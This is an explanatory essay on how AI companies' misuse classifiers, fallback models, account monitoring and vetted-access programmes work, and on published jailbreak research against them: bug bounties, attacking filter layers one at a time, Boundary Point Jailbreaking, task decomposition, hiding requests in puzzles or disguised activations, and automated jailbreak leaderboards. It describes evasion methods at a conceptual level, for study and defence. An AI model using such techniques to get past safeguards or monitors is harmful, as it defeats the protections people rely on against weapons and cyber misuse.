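Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this extra caution a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

To see how the margin helps against jailbreaks, suppose a classifier gives a harmful request a risk score of 0.9, and a clever disguise lowers the score to 0.4. A filter that blocks everything above 0.5 would let the disguised request through, while one that blocks everything above 0.1 would still stop it. The second filter would also block every harmless request that scored between 0.1 and 0.5. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the wider boundary may therefore unlock only harmless requests.

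In its account of the cyber safeguards, Anthropic divides security work into four categories:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems. The classifiers aim to block all of these.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and writing exploits. The classifiers block these too, although they are part of many security professionals' daily work.
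- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding flaws that other available tools can already find. The classifiers block a large fraction of these as part of the safety margin.
- **Benign uses**, such as debugging, fixing known flaws and analysing logs. The classifiers should allow these, though the margin still catches some.

The margin for biology was wider still. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked rather than delay the release by weeks or months to refine the classifier. In August, it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. Blocks on biology questions fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, mostly helping people with health and educational questions. Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug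 development because the classifiers still blocked dual-use work such as virology, toxicology and molecular design.

Tech Jack Solutions cites early data from Anthropic in which the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. As with the earlier filters, the effect varies widely between users. For example, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports independent tests in which refusals counted as failures. Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions on ordinary science, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th.

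### Sending blocked requests to a weaker model

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to a less capable Claude model and tells the user. The fallback was Opus 4.8 at first, and by August Anthropic was using the newer Opus 5 for biology. The weaker model has its own safeguards and less knowledge that could be dangerous. Users with harmless requests still get an answer, so Anthropic can tolerate more false alarms than if every block ended in a refusal.

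How much the user loses when safeguards switch models depends on the gap between the models. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted answers to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of the switch, but it suggests that the fallback was worse than Fable 5 and much better than no answer.

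Users also need to know when a safeguard has changed the answer. Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards on work related to developing advanced AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that after AI researchers complained, Anthropic apologised, agreed to make the safeguards visible, and warned that users might see more false alarms as it refined the classifiers. Hidden safeguards give attackers less information, but honest users may blame the model or their own work for a poor result, and researchers measuring what the model can do get unreliable results.

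### Watching accounts and vetting users

Account-level review can use evidence that a single exchange doesn't provide. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of an attacker's attempts and wrongly blocks 0.05% of an ordinary user's exchanges. After 100 exchanges, the attacker would have about 95 blocks and the ordinary user an average of 0.05. The attacker would stand out, even though a single block is weak evidence that a user is an attacker.

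The contrast is weaker for people whose work resembles misuse. A toxicologist might be blocked dozens of times in a week of legitimate research. Attackers can also spread their attempts across several accounts. OpenAI's threat planning covers people who split a harmful project into permissible pieces across sessions, accounts and products.

OpenAI responds in stages, with bans as the most severe measure. For accounts it considers higher risk, it switches Astra to a stricter setting that refuses most of the dual-use cyber work it would normally allow, and it monitors more of the user's activity. Users it wrongly classifies as higher risk therefore lose useful help and more of their privacy, even if they aren't banned. Anthropic uses real-time classifiers and also analyses patterns of misuse afterwards.

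Filters can also stop qualified people from doing their work, and vetted access addresses this problem. Anthropic offers selected organisations Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to several models with more permissive biology safeguards.

Test results for Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for security work, show how much help with such work ordinary users lose. With standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is dangerous. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. On simulated attacks for authorised security testing, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even vetted users face limits. In a separate test of advanced cyber tasks outside the programme's intended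 scope, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests.

These programmes let a company keep strict filters for the public while giving vetted professionals help that those filters would block. But applicants must prove who they are and what they do, which is probably easier for a large firm than for an independent researcher or a small laboratory. Access starts with few users, as when OpenAI first offered Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Trusted accounts also become targets, because an attacker who takes one over gets its looser safeguards. Even trusted users therefore need some monitoring, and OpenAI includes compromised accounts in its threat planning.

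## How have the filters held up against determined attackers?

Human testers, who can adapt their attacks to what a filter blocks, have found few universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers, often after dozens of hours of work. Automated attacks have since done better. In late 2025 a program broke both Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters using only feedback on whether each attempt had been blocked.

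### Thousands of hours of human attacks

Anthropic first ran a two-month bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report weaknesses, on the prototype filters that were too cautious to deploy. Participants got a description of how the system worked and ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten. An answer counted if it earned at least half as many marks as an unprotected model's answer, using a list of technical details as the marking scheme.

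Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants. It counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but when Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five.

Even the lower standard probably overstated the attackers' success. In the best reports, attackers mostly reworded a question until it sounded harmless, or drew out very long answers that scored points through their length. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. In one report, the model did seem to answer every question, but the attack had exploited a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the answer.

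In February 2025, Anthropic opened a week-long challenge to the public, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants later did. Sharma and colleagues judged one of the four jailbreaks universal. They considered another borderline because its author had to feed the model parts of an answer. Successful techniques included encoding the answer so that the output classifier couldn't read it, and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words.

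The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader showed participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a novice could otherwise learn only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate people who kept triggering them and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

People often quote the hours spent on these tests as if they measured the same thing, but they cover different filters and periods.

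| Test | Hours | What the hours cover | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty, first-generation prototype | Over 3,000 | Two months, 183 active participants | 0 |
| Public challenge, first generation | About 3,700 | One week, 339 participants | 1 |
| Second generation | 1,736 | Attempts on the final system only | 0 |

The figure of "over 3,000" hours is cautious, since Sharma and colleagues' mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calculated the estimate from usage logs and adjusted it using participants' own reports, which may have made it too high. The count of 339 participants in the challenge is probably too low, since Anthropic's chart shows the same number passing the first level.

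Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs for the second generation of filters. They counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
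| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

Four of the 13 jailbreaks against the rebuilt first-generation system got the model to answer all eight questions, and these four took attackers an average of 27 hours. One jailbreak did so against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none did against the final system.

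The final system's record looks best, but it is based on a single discovery. If high-risk vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a steady rate, 198,000 attempts on a system exactly as weak as the cascade would find 1.7 on average, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. For a system as weak as the rebuilt first generation, the chance of one or none would be about 12%. The results suggest an improvement on the first generation, but they can't show that the final system is stronger than the cascade. Anthropic also changed the prizes, half the questions and the protected model between tests.

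The comparison with the cascade matters because people have broken the cascade. No jailbreak from the bounty programme got fully detailed answers to all eight questions, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreaks therefore shows only that the participants didn't find one with the skills, tools and time they had.

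### Defeating the layers one at a time

Layered defences work best when an attacker has to get past every layer at once. Suppose a system has three layers, and one in 1,000 of an attacker's tricks gets past any given layer. If the attacker learns only whether an attempt got past all three, success takes about a billion attempts (1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000). If the attacker can tell from the replies which layer stopped each attempt, they can find a trick that gets past the first layer, keep it, and move on to the next. That takes about 3,000 attempts, provided the three tricks still work when combined.

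*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) tested this strategy. The researchers, mainly at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, built a layered system from open-weight models. One classifier checked the input to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and another checked its output. They set the filters to block 15% of harmless queries, far more than a company would accept, which favoured the defence.

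The strongest existing attack tested, which rephrases requests persuasively, never succeeded against the best system on a set of unambiguously harmful requests. An attack that developed a jailbreak for each layer in turn and then combined them succeeded on 71% of the same requests. That figure is for the best of four combinations, with 40 rephrasings of each request, but it counts only answers with the highest harmfulness score.

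The layers still made the attack less effective. The text that got past the filters also distracted the model, so the combined attack did worse on an unprotected model than persuasive rephrasing alone did. An attacker therefore can't always find a way past each layer separately and then combine the methods.

McKenzie and colleagues also developed jailbreaks against a substitute system that they fully controlled, then used them on the target, where they succeeded on 33% of requests. The test slightly favoured the attackers, because the researchers chose the jailbreaks by checking them against the target's individual filters. The transferred jailbreaks worked only if the filter checked the answer once it was complete, so they would have failed against filters like Anthropic's, which check an answer as the model writes it.

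The general strategy did carry over to commercial systems. McKenzie and colleagues report finding weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking their components separately. Claude's programming interface revealed which layer had blocked a request, and attackers could infer this for GPT-5 from indirect clues. The researchers recommend making all refusals look alike and running every check even after one has blocked a request, so that response times don't reveal which one did. They also advise companies not to publish their filters or closely related ones.

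Anthropic's openness with honest users conflicts with this advice. When Fable 5's safeguards divert a request to a weaker model, Anthropic notifies the user, and an attacker can learn from that notice that the classifier stopped the request, not the model.

### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues showed in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) that an attacker can succeed with even less information. The only feedback their program, BPJ, gets is whether the filter blocked an attempt. The team works at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models and their safeguards.

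One bit per attempt gives an attacker very little to learn from, especially at first, when a strong filter blocks nearly everything and a small improvement to an attack looks the same as no improvement. BPJ gets a usable signal by starting with easier versions of the task, making them harder as the attack improves, and concentrating on borderline cases, where a small change can alter the filter's decision. Davies and colleagues have withheld the code, the successful attacks and the details needed to repeat this against commercial filters.

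BPJ was tested in November 2025 on the filters that guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 against biological misuse. The scores in the table measure how many specific technical details the answers contained.

| | Anthropic's classifiers | OpenAI's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to develop the attack | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of developing it | About $330 | About $210 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
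| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score within 50 queries | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Average with simple follow-up prompting | 68% | Not reported |
| Best within 50 queries, with follow-up prompting | 80.4% | Not reported |

This test used different questions from those used to develop the attacks, so both jailbreaks were universal. Anthropic confirmed that the one against its classifiers would have counted as universal in its bounty programme. Both companies said they knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had produced a universal jailbreak against these filters without starting from human-written jailbreaks.

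The averages leave out empty replies, so they overstate what an attacker would have got from a typical query. The two columns are also not a fair basis for ranking the companies, because the question sets differed and the attack on Anthropic's system had to get both the question and the answer past the classifiers.

The low prices also need careful reading, because they cover only the final run. BPJ took months to develop, and UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The companies had also exempted the testers' accounts from bans. The repeated blocks would probably have gotten an ordinary account banned before the attack was finished.

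BPJ attacked only the filters. Davies and colleagues used a simple human-written jailbreak to get past the models' own refusals. They describe such jailbreaks as much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers, so refusal training was the weaker layer in these two systems.

Davies and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 on 27 November 2025, a few days before the shadow deployment of Anthropic's final system began, so BPJ probably faced an earlier version. The result therefore doesn't directly contradict the 1,736 hours in which nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Both companies have since reproduced the attack and developed specific measures against it, but UK AISI's account gives no results for those measures.

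### Looking for patterns across traffic

UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone can stop BPJ. Every classifier has borderline cases, and the attack uses them to measure its progress. The institute recommends monitoring batches of traffic as well, because BPJ's weakness is that it needs many attempts.

Suppose a filter blocks half of BPJ's 660,000 attempts, or 330,000. If the company closed each account after 100 blocks, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts. Those accounts would also send similar text, since each version of the attack differs only slightly from the one before.

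This kind of monitoring works best while someone is developing an attack. Once they have a universal jailbreak, they can use it with few queries and share it with others. Attackers can also do most of the development on other systems. McKenzie and colleagues' transferred jailbreaks needed only 40 attempts per request on the target system, which would be much harder to notice than hundreds of thousands. Their advice to keep filters and similar models private therefore complements UK AISI's advice to monitor traffic.

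### Jailbreaks that testers found before launch

Companies also let outside specialists attack new models before release. UK AISI spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't verify the final version.

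The next model's filters blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity. Even so, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each reported jailbreak before launch, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

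Unlike real attackers, the testers could read the exact policy and the monitor's reasoning, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. "Within hours" is therefore a poor estimate of how long an outsider would need. But BPJ succeeded without any of this help, so keeping a filter's details secret slows attackers down but doesn't necessarily stop them.

OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using computing time equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and on none after OpenAI added further protections. OpenAI had fixed this attack,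 but a new search might still succeed.

On a deliberately difficult test set, GPT-5.6's monitors caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases. Attacks and legitimate security work often involve the same steps, which may make cyber misuse harder to recognise.

OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that work on only one task. A serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and the company argues that the effort required would rise exponentially if each exchange needed its own jailbreak. This is true only if a single block ends the attempt. Suppose each of 50 exchanges has a 50% chance of getting through. Completing all 50 without a block would take about 2^50, or a million billion, attempts on average. If the attacker can retry each blocked exchange and continue, the attack would take about 100 exchanges on average. The argument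 therefore depends on OpenAI ending suspicious sessions or restricting accounts quickly.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, is much more resistant to jailbreaks, including over long tasks. OpenAI ran the tests itself, retrying jailbreaks from earlier rounds and adding new automated attacks. The retests again show only that known attacks no longer work. Anthropic's Fable 5 had already needed a new classifier that summer, after the Amazon researchers' discovery.

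Such findings are typical of UK AISI's testing. According to the UK government's summary of the institute's first two years of testing, safeguards are improving, but every system it tested could still be bypassed in some way.

### Splitting a harmful task into harmless parts

Even a filter that judged every exchange correctly could fail to stop a harmful project, because an attacker can split the project into questions that are harmless on their own. This is known as decomposition. Someone planning to break into a company's network might ask how a common program handles passwords, how to read its error logs, and how to automate a series of web requests. Students and engineers ask such questions every day, so blocking the questions would be over-refusal, but allowing them may help the attacker. Sharma and colleagues saw participants in the bug bounty use decomposition, although none of them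 got answers to all ten questions.

Decomposition works only if every necessary part can pass as harmless, which is easier for some projects than for others. Even at the lower standard of detail, only four reports in the bug bounty answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest. Companies can also block the parts that are most useful for weapons. OpenAI's filters restrict some dual-use laboratory help, such as troubleshooting experiments with respiratory viruses, which also hinders researchers who need that help for legitimate work.

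The attacker must also know how to divide the project and put the answers together. Novices, whom Anthropic's filters are mainly meant to stop, usually lack that knowledge, but they might use another model to do the planning. Some bounty participants already used other language models to help develop their attacks, and a capable open-weight model without safeguards could suggest which harmless questions to ask. A novice's ignorance will therefore probably offer less protection as open-weight models improve.

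Finally, the attacker has to stop anyone from connecting the parts, and a long project gives a company more chances to notice. In early tests on simulated plans for new biological threats, OpenAI's safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that testers sent. If each detection were independent, someone who needed two such prompts would have only a 0.4% chance of sending both unnoticed. But a disguise that hides one prompt may also hide the next, and splitting the project well would leave few key prompts to detect.

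OpenAI's automated systems also look for harmful patterns across conversations. Companies that build products on its models can label requests with an identifier for each end user, which helps OpenAI trace misuse to one person, but the label is optional. An attacker can also divide the questions between several companies' models so that no company sees the whole project.

### Can a filter weaker than the model catch everything?

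In 2025, computer scientists used ideas from cryptography to argue more generally that a filter can't catch every harmful request if it can perform less computation than the model it protects. An attacker could hide a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has enough computation to solve but the filter doesn't. The model could then solve the puzzle and answer the request. The filter couldn't distinguish this prompt from one that hides a harmless request in the same kind of puzzle, so it would have to block both or allow both.

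The argument assumes that such puzzles exist and that the filter has no shortcut for solving them faster or guessing what is inside. Cryptographers routinely make unproven assumptions of this kind. Companies do use filters weaker than their models, such as Anthropic's Haiku-based classifier, because checking every exchange with an equally large model would be expensive.

Other assumptions fit real systems less well. A filter could block every puzzle it can't read, and this would cause little over-refusal in ordinary conversation because few people send such puzzles to a chat model. Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication. Blocking unreadable input would cause more over-refusal in coding agents, which often handle compressed or encrypted files for legitimate reasons.

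The model must also solve the puzzle and still answer well. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks that scattered a request through other text and disguised the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. These attacks were much simpler than a cryptographic puzzle. An agent that can run code might avoid some of this loss by decoding the request with a program.

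If a filter also checks the model's answers, an attacker has to hide the request and get the model to answer in a form that the attacker can read but the filter can't. Cunningham and colleagues found that attacks which scattered the pieces of a request often became detectable once the model began to reassemble them.

A probe on the model's activations weakens the argument further. If the model has solved the puzzle, its activations may already reveal the harmful request, so the probe doesn't need enough computing power to solve it again. The argument applies most directly to filters that check only the input and output text. However, McKenzie and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers got past activation monitors by disguising the activations.

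## Have jailbreaks become harder to find, and on which systems?

Jailbreaks have become harder to find on a few companies' models, mainly on the topics those companies defend most. Between 2024 and 2025, the time UK AISI's experts needed to break a leading model's safeguards against biological misuse rose from minutes to hours. Progress on other topics and other models has been much slower. In July 2026, a program that combined known tricks at random found universal jailbreaks for two of four flagship models, for less than $300 each on average.

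### Minutes and hours

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) summarises two years of tests on more than 30 systems. In one comparison of two leading models released six months apart, an expert needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model, using a publicly known weakness. The later model took over seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. With these jailbreaks, the models' answers were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

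Xander Davies, first author of the Boundary Point Jailbreaking paper, gave more figures of this kind in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). The table combines them with the institute's comparison.

| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart (biological misuse) | About 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| Topic, on one model | About 10 minutes (other harms) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) | About 30 |
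| Provider, recent models (biological misuse) | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | About 10 |

The topic of a request affected how hard a jailbreak was to find almost as much as six months of progress did. Companies build some filters for a single kind of misuse, so finding a jailbreak can take hours for weapons questions but very little time for another topic. Protection can be uneven even within one kind of misuse, and UK AISI found that models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

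Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on what the experts already know. The 10-minute result mostly shows how quickly someone can apply a published attack. Without one, breaking the same model might have taken hours. Attackers also improve, so a defence that took seven hours to break in 2025 may be stronger than one that would have taken seven hours in 2023. The measure leaves out preparation too. Boundary Point Jailbreaking took months to develop, but running a finished attack program takes little human effort.

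Luck matters too. Suppose an expert has the same chance of success in every minute of searching. If two models are equally hard to break, the chance that the search on the later one takes at least r times as long as the search on the earlier one is

P = 1/(1 + r).

UK AISI took 10 minutes to break the earlier model and seven hours, 42 times as long, to break the later one. If the two models were equally hard to break, the chance of the later one taking at least 42 times as long would be about 2%, so the later model was very probably harder to break. But if each time comes from a single search, the true ratio between the average times could be anywhere from about 1 to about 1,600, with 95% confidence. UK AISI doesn't say how many searches it ran, and more of them would narrow the range.

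The institute's results from 2026 aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Its experts spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 and often needed only hours for GPT-5.6. But those jailbreaks were for cyberattacks, and the testers of GPT-5.6 could read the monitor's reasoning. The similar times therefore don't show that progress has stopped.

Models are easier to compare when a program repeats the same procedure on each one. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models from 0 to 100 on their resistance to three sets of attacks. Two of the sets, "Jailbroken" and "Cipher", contain fixed attacks. The third, PAIR (2023), uses a language model that keeps revising its prompts to suit each target.

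| Model | Jailbroken | Cipher | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 99 | 72 | 41 |
| Claude 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 65 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 99 | 97 | 75 |
| Grok 3 | 68 | 74 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99 | 97 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 | 95 | 96 | 20 |

The table includes an older and a newer model from each of three developers, and in each case the newer one resisted PAIR better. This supports UK AISI's finding that some models have become harder to jailbreak. It's weaker evidence that models resist new attacks better, because developers had two years to train against PAIR. The newer models differ little on the fixed attacks. Gemini 3 resists those almost as well as Claude 4.5 does, but PAIR jailbreaks Gemini 3 most of the time.

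### Did the models get smarter, or did companies try harder?

A more capable model might be better at recognising what an attacker wants. UK AISI checked this using a public competition it ran with Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, in which people attacked AI agents from many developers. The institute compared each model's resistance to attack with its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

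In a linear fit, capability accounted for 9.7% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31). More capable models were slightly more resistant, but the difference was small compared with the fortyfold gap in expert time. UK AISI infers that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort companies put into building, testing and deploying them.

The competition can't establish this by itself, because it didn't measure effort. The remaining 90% of the variation could come from measurement noise or differences in training that have little to do with spending. A weak overall correlation can hide a real effect of capability if some companies release very capable models with few safeguards. Results for agents may also not carry over to ordinary conversations.

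Davies's comparison of topics is better evidence, since a model has the same general capability whichever topic an attacker chooses. Something specific to biology must explain why finding a jailbreak took five hours instead of 10 minutes. Dedicated filters are the obvious explanation, but UK AISI notes that topics with fewer legitimate uses may also be easier to defend, because a company can block more requests without annoying ordinary users.

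Comparisons between models from the same company support the same conclusion. F5 Labs, whose parent company sells security products, publishes its own scores for capability and security. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest capability score and a security score of 98.01. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller and older model, scored 97.40 for security. Grok 4.5 was xAI's most capable model on the leaderboard, but its security score of 45.20 was the lowest of any model, down from 70.28 for Grok 4.3. F5 Labs' parent company has an interest in the subject, but that doesn't obviously explain why xAI's score fell while Anthropic's stayed high.

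SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the flagship model that OpenAI released in November. With the biological classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, although versions with the full safeguards refused them throughout the testing. Earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused such requests under conditions similar to those of the early version. SecureBio reported the problem, and about a week later OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test.

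These were plain requests, not jailbreaks, but the episode shows that a new, highly capable model can comply with requests its predecessor refused. Refusal training evidently doesn't improve automatically as models get better, though a developer can restore lost refusals within days.

UK AISI is probably right that capability alone doesn't make a model secure. "Effort" is a vaguer explanation, because no company has published what it spends on safeguards, and some may spend the money better than others. Capability can also help developers improve their safeguards, as when newer models helped Anthropic build more efficient filters. But UK AISI points out that a highly capable model may understand a language or code that a weaker filter can't read, which gives attackers a way around the filter.

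### A hundred million possible jailbreaks

In July 2026, FAR.AI published the most systematic comparison so far of different companies' safeguards. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks and recombined them automatically:

- 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request, for instance inside a story or an unfinished document.
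- 21 additions that make the model more willing to comply, such as a persona or a false claim of authority.
- 17 transformations of the text, including encodings and images of text.
- 6 fixed follow-up messages, sent after the model's first answer.

Most of the ideas came from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Timm's team rewrote them because companies tend to patch the exact wording of popular jailbreaks. The blocks allow more than 100 million valid combinations, so the team tested a random sample of 1,000, plus another 500 designed by an experienced red-teamer. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies roughly evenly.

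The test requests covered five domains of threat (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber), with 72 requests in each. Half asked for specialised technical content with no stated motive, and half were plainly malicious. Each jailbreak was first tested on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half of them, it was tested on 24 new requests, and if it succeeded on half of those too, it was tested on all 72. A jailbreak that worked on at least 75% of a domain's requests counted as universal.

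| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-designed | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The expert's jailbreaks worked much more broadly than the random ones. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's jailbreaks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains.

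But the expert mostly exploited the same weak points as the random search. On the two weaker models, the expert's jailbreaks and the random ones nearly always succeeded most in the same domains (a rank correlation of 0.93). FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), reports a total of 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. Many of them share their main ingredients, so the number of separate weaknesses is probably much smaller.

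Timm and colleagues also tested some of the models' predecessors and found no universal jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either, so this test can't show whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's newer models are any stronger. The expert found ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did about as badly or worse in the other four domains. F5's single score for Grok would not show this improvement in biology.

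### What the dollar figures mean

The costs of $58 and $278 are averages: the total spent on the random search, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one and would stop there. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for someone who screens each candidate on eight requests and confirms the promising ones on about 100:

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × N × d

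Here c is the price of a query, s is the share of candidates that pass the screening, N is the average number of candidates the attacker must try before finding a universal one, and d is a correction for near-duplicates. Near-duplicates raise the cost because they tend to fail together, so the attacker has fewer independent chances of success.

By this measure, a universal jailbreak for a single domain cost between $102 and $206 on Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, leaving out biology, where the random search found none. An attacker who skipped the screening would have paid several times more. All the estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would pay.

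For models and domains where the search found nothing, Timm and colleagues give a lower limit of $14,200 on the cost. This limit is the same in every such case, so it can't be used to rank Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol. The claim that costs differ more than a hundredfold also depends on it. On the single-domain estimates, which are the fairest comparison, the gap is at least 69 to 139 times for Grok 4.5 and 24 to 46 times for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

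FAR.AI overstates one result in its summary for general readers, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. But the random search found no universal biology jailbreak on that model, and most of the jailbreaks it did find worked in only one domain. The summary puts the cost for cyberattacks, the cheapest domain, at $24.

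### The judge's mistakes and the biology results

An automatic judge rated each answer for compliance, relevance, and how much of the expected harmful detail it contained. An answer counted as harmful only if it passed on all three. In a comparison with human labels on 600 answers, the judge wrongly passed only 2.3% of failed jailbreaks but missed 23.6% of successful ones.

This makes the 75% threshold much stricter than it looks. If a jailbreak truly works on a share a of requests, the judge will on average report

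0.764 × a + 0.023 × (1 − a).

For this to reach 75%, a must be about 98%. A jailbreak that really worked on nine requests in ten would usually fall short.

The problem is worst in biology, where the judge missed a third of real successes. At that rate, it would count an average of only 48 successes for a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests, fewer than the 54 needed to qualify as universal. The miss rate can't have been that high for every jailbreak, because ten did qualify on Grok 4.3. Still, missed successes may partly explain why the random search found no universal biology jailbreaks.

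Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some jailbreaks, but argue that this doesn't affect the comparison between models. That seems right for Grok 4.5 and Fable 5, where the gap is large. But a result of zero doesn't prove that a model is safe, because the search may have missed jailbreaks.

### What can a search that finds nothing show?

If a share p of all the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for a model, the chance of drawing 1,000 without finding one would be (1 − p)^1000. Setting this equal to 5% gives

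p = −ln(0.05)/1000 ≈ 3/1000.

By the statistical rule of three, if n independent trials produce no successes, the success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. So probably fewer than 0.3% of the combinations are universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, at least of a kind the judge would recognise.

But 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so as many as 300,000 combinations could still work. The evidence is weaker for any single strategy, because each of the 23 core strategies appeared in only about 43 random combinations. By the same rule, up to about 7% of the combinations based on it could still work.

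The expert's failure to find a universal jailbreak for the stronger models makes a random rate near 0.3% less likely. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the expert's jailbreaks were 26 times as likely as random ones to be universal, and on Grok 4.5 they were 12 times as likely. If expertise helped as much against the stronger models, a random rate of 0.3% would mean that about 4% to 8% of the expert's jailbreaks were universal, or roughly 18 to 39 out of 500, but none were. This doesn't prove that the random rate is lower, because one person designed all 500 from the same blocks, and someone else might know a trick that works.

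The rule of three also covers only the attacks in the pool. Timm and colleagues left out every attack that adapts to the target's replies, such as GCG and Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because running them against every model would have cost too much. They expect fixed attacks to do relatively badly against the best-defended systems.

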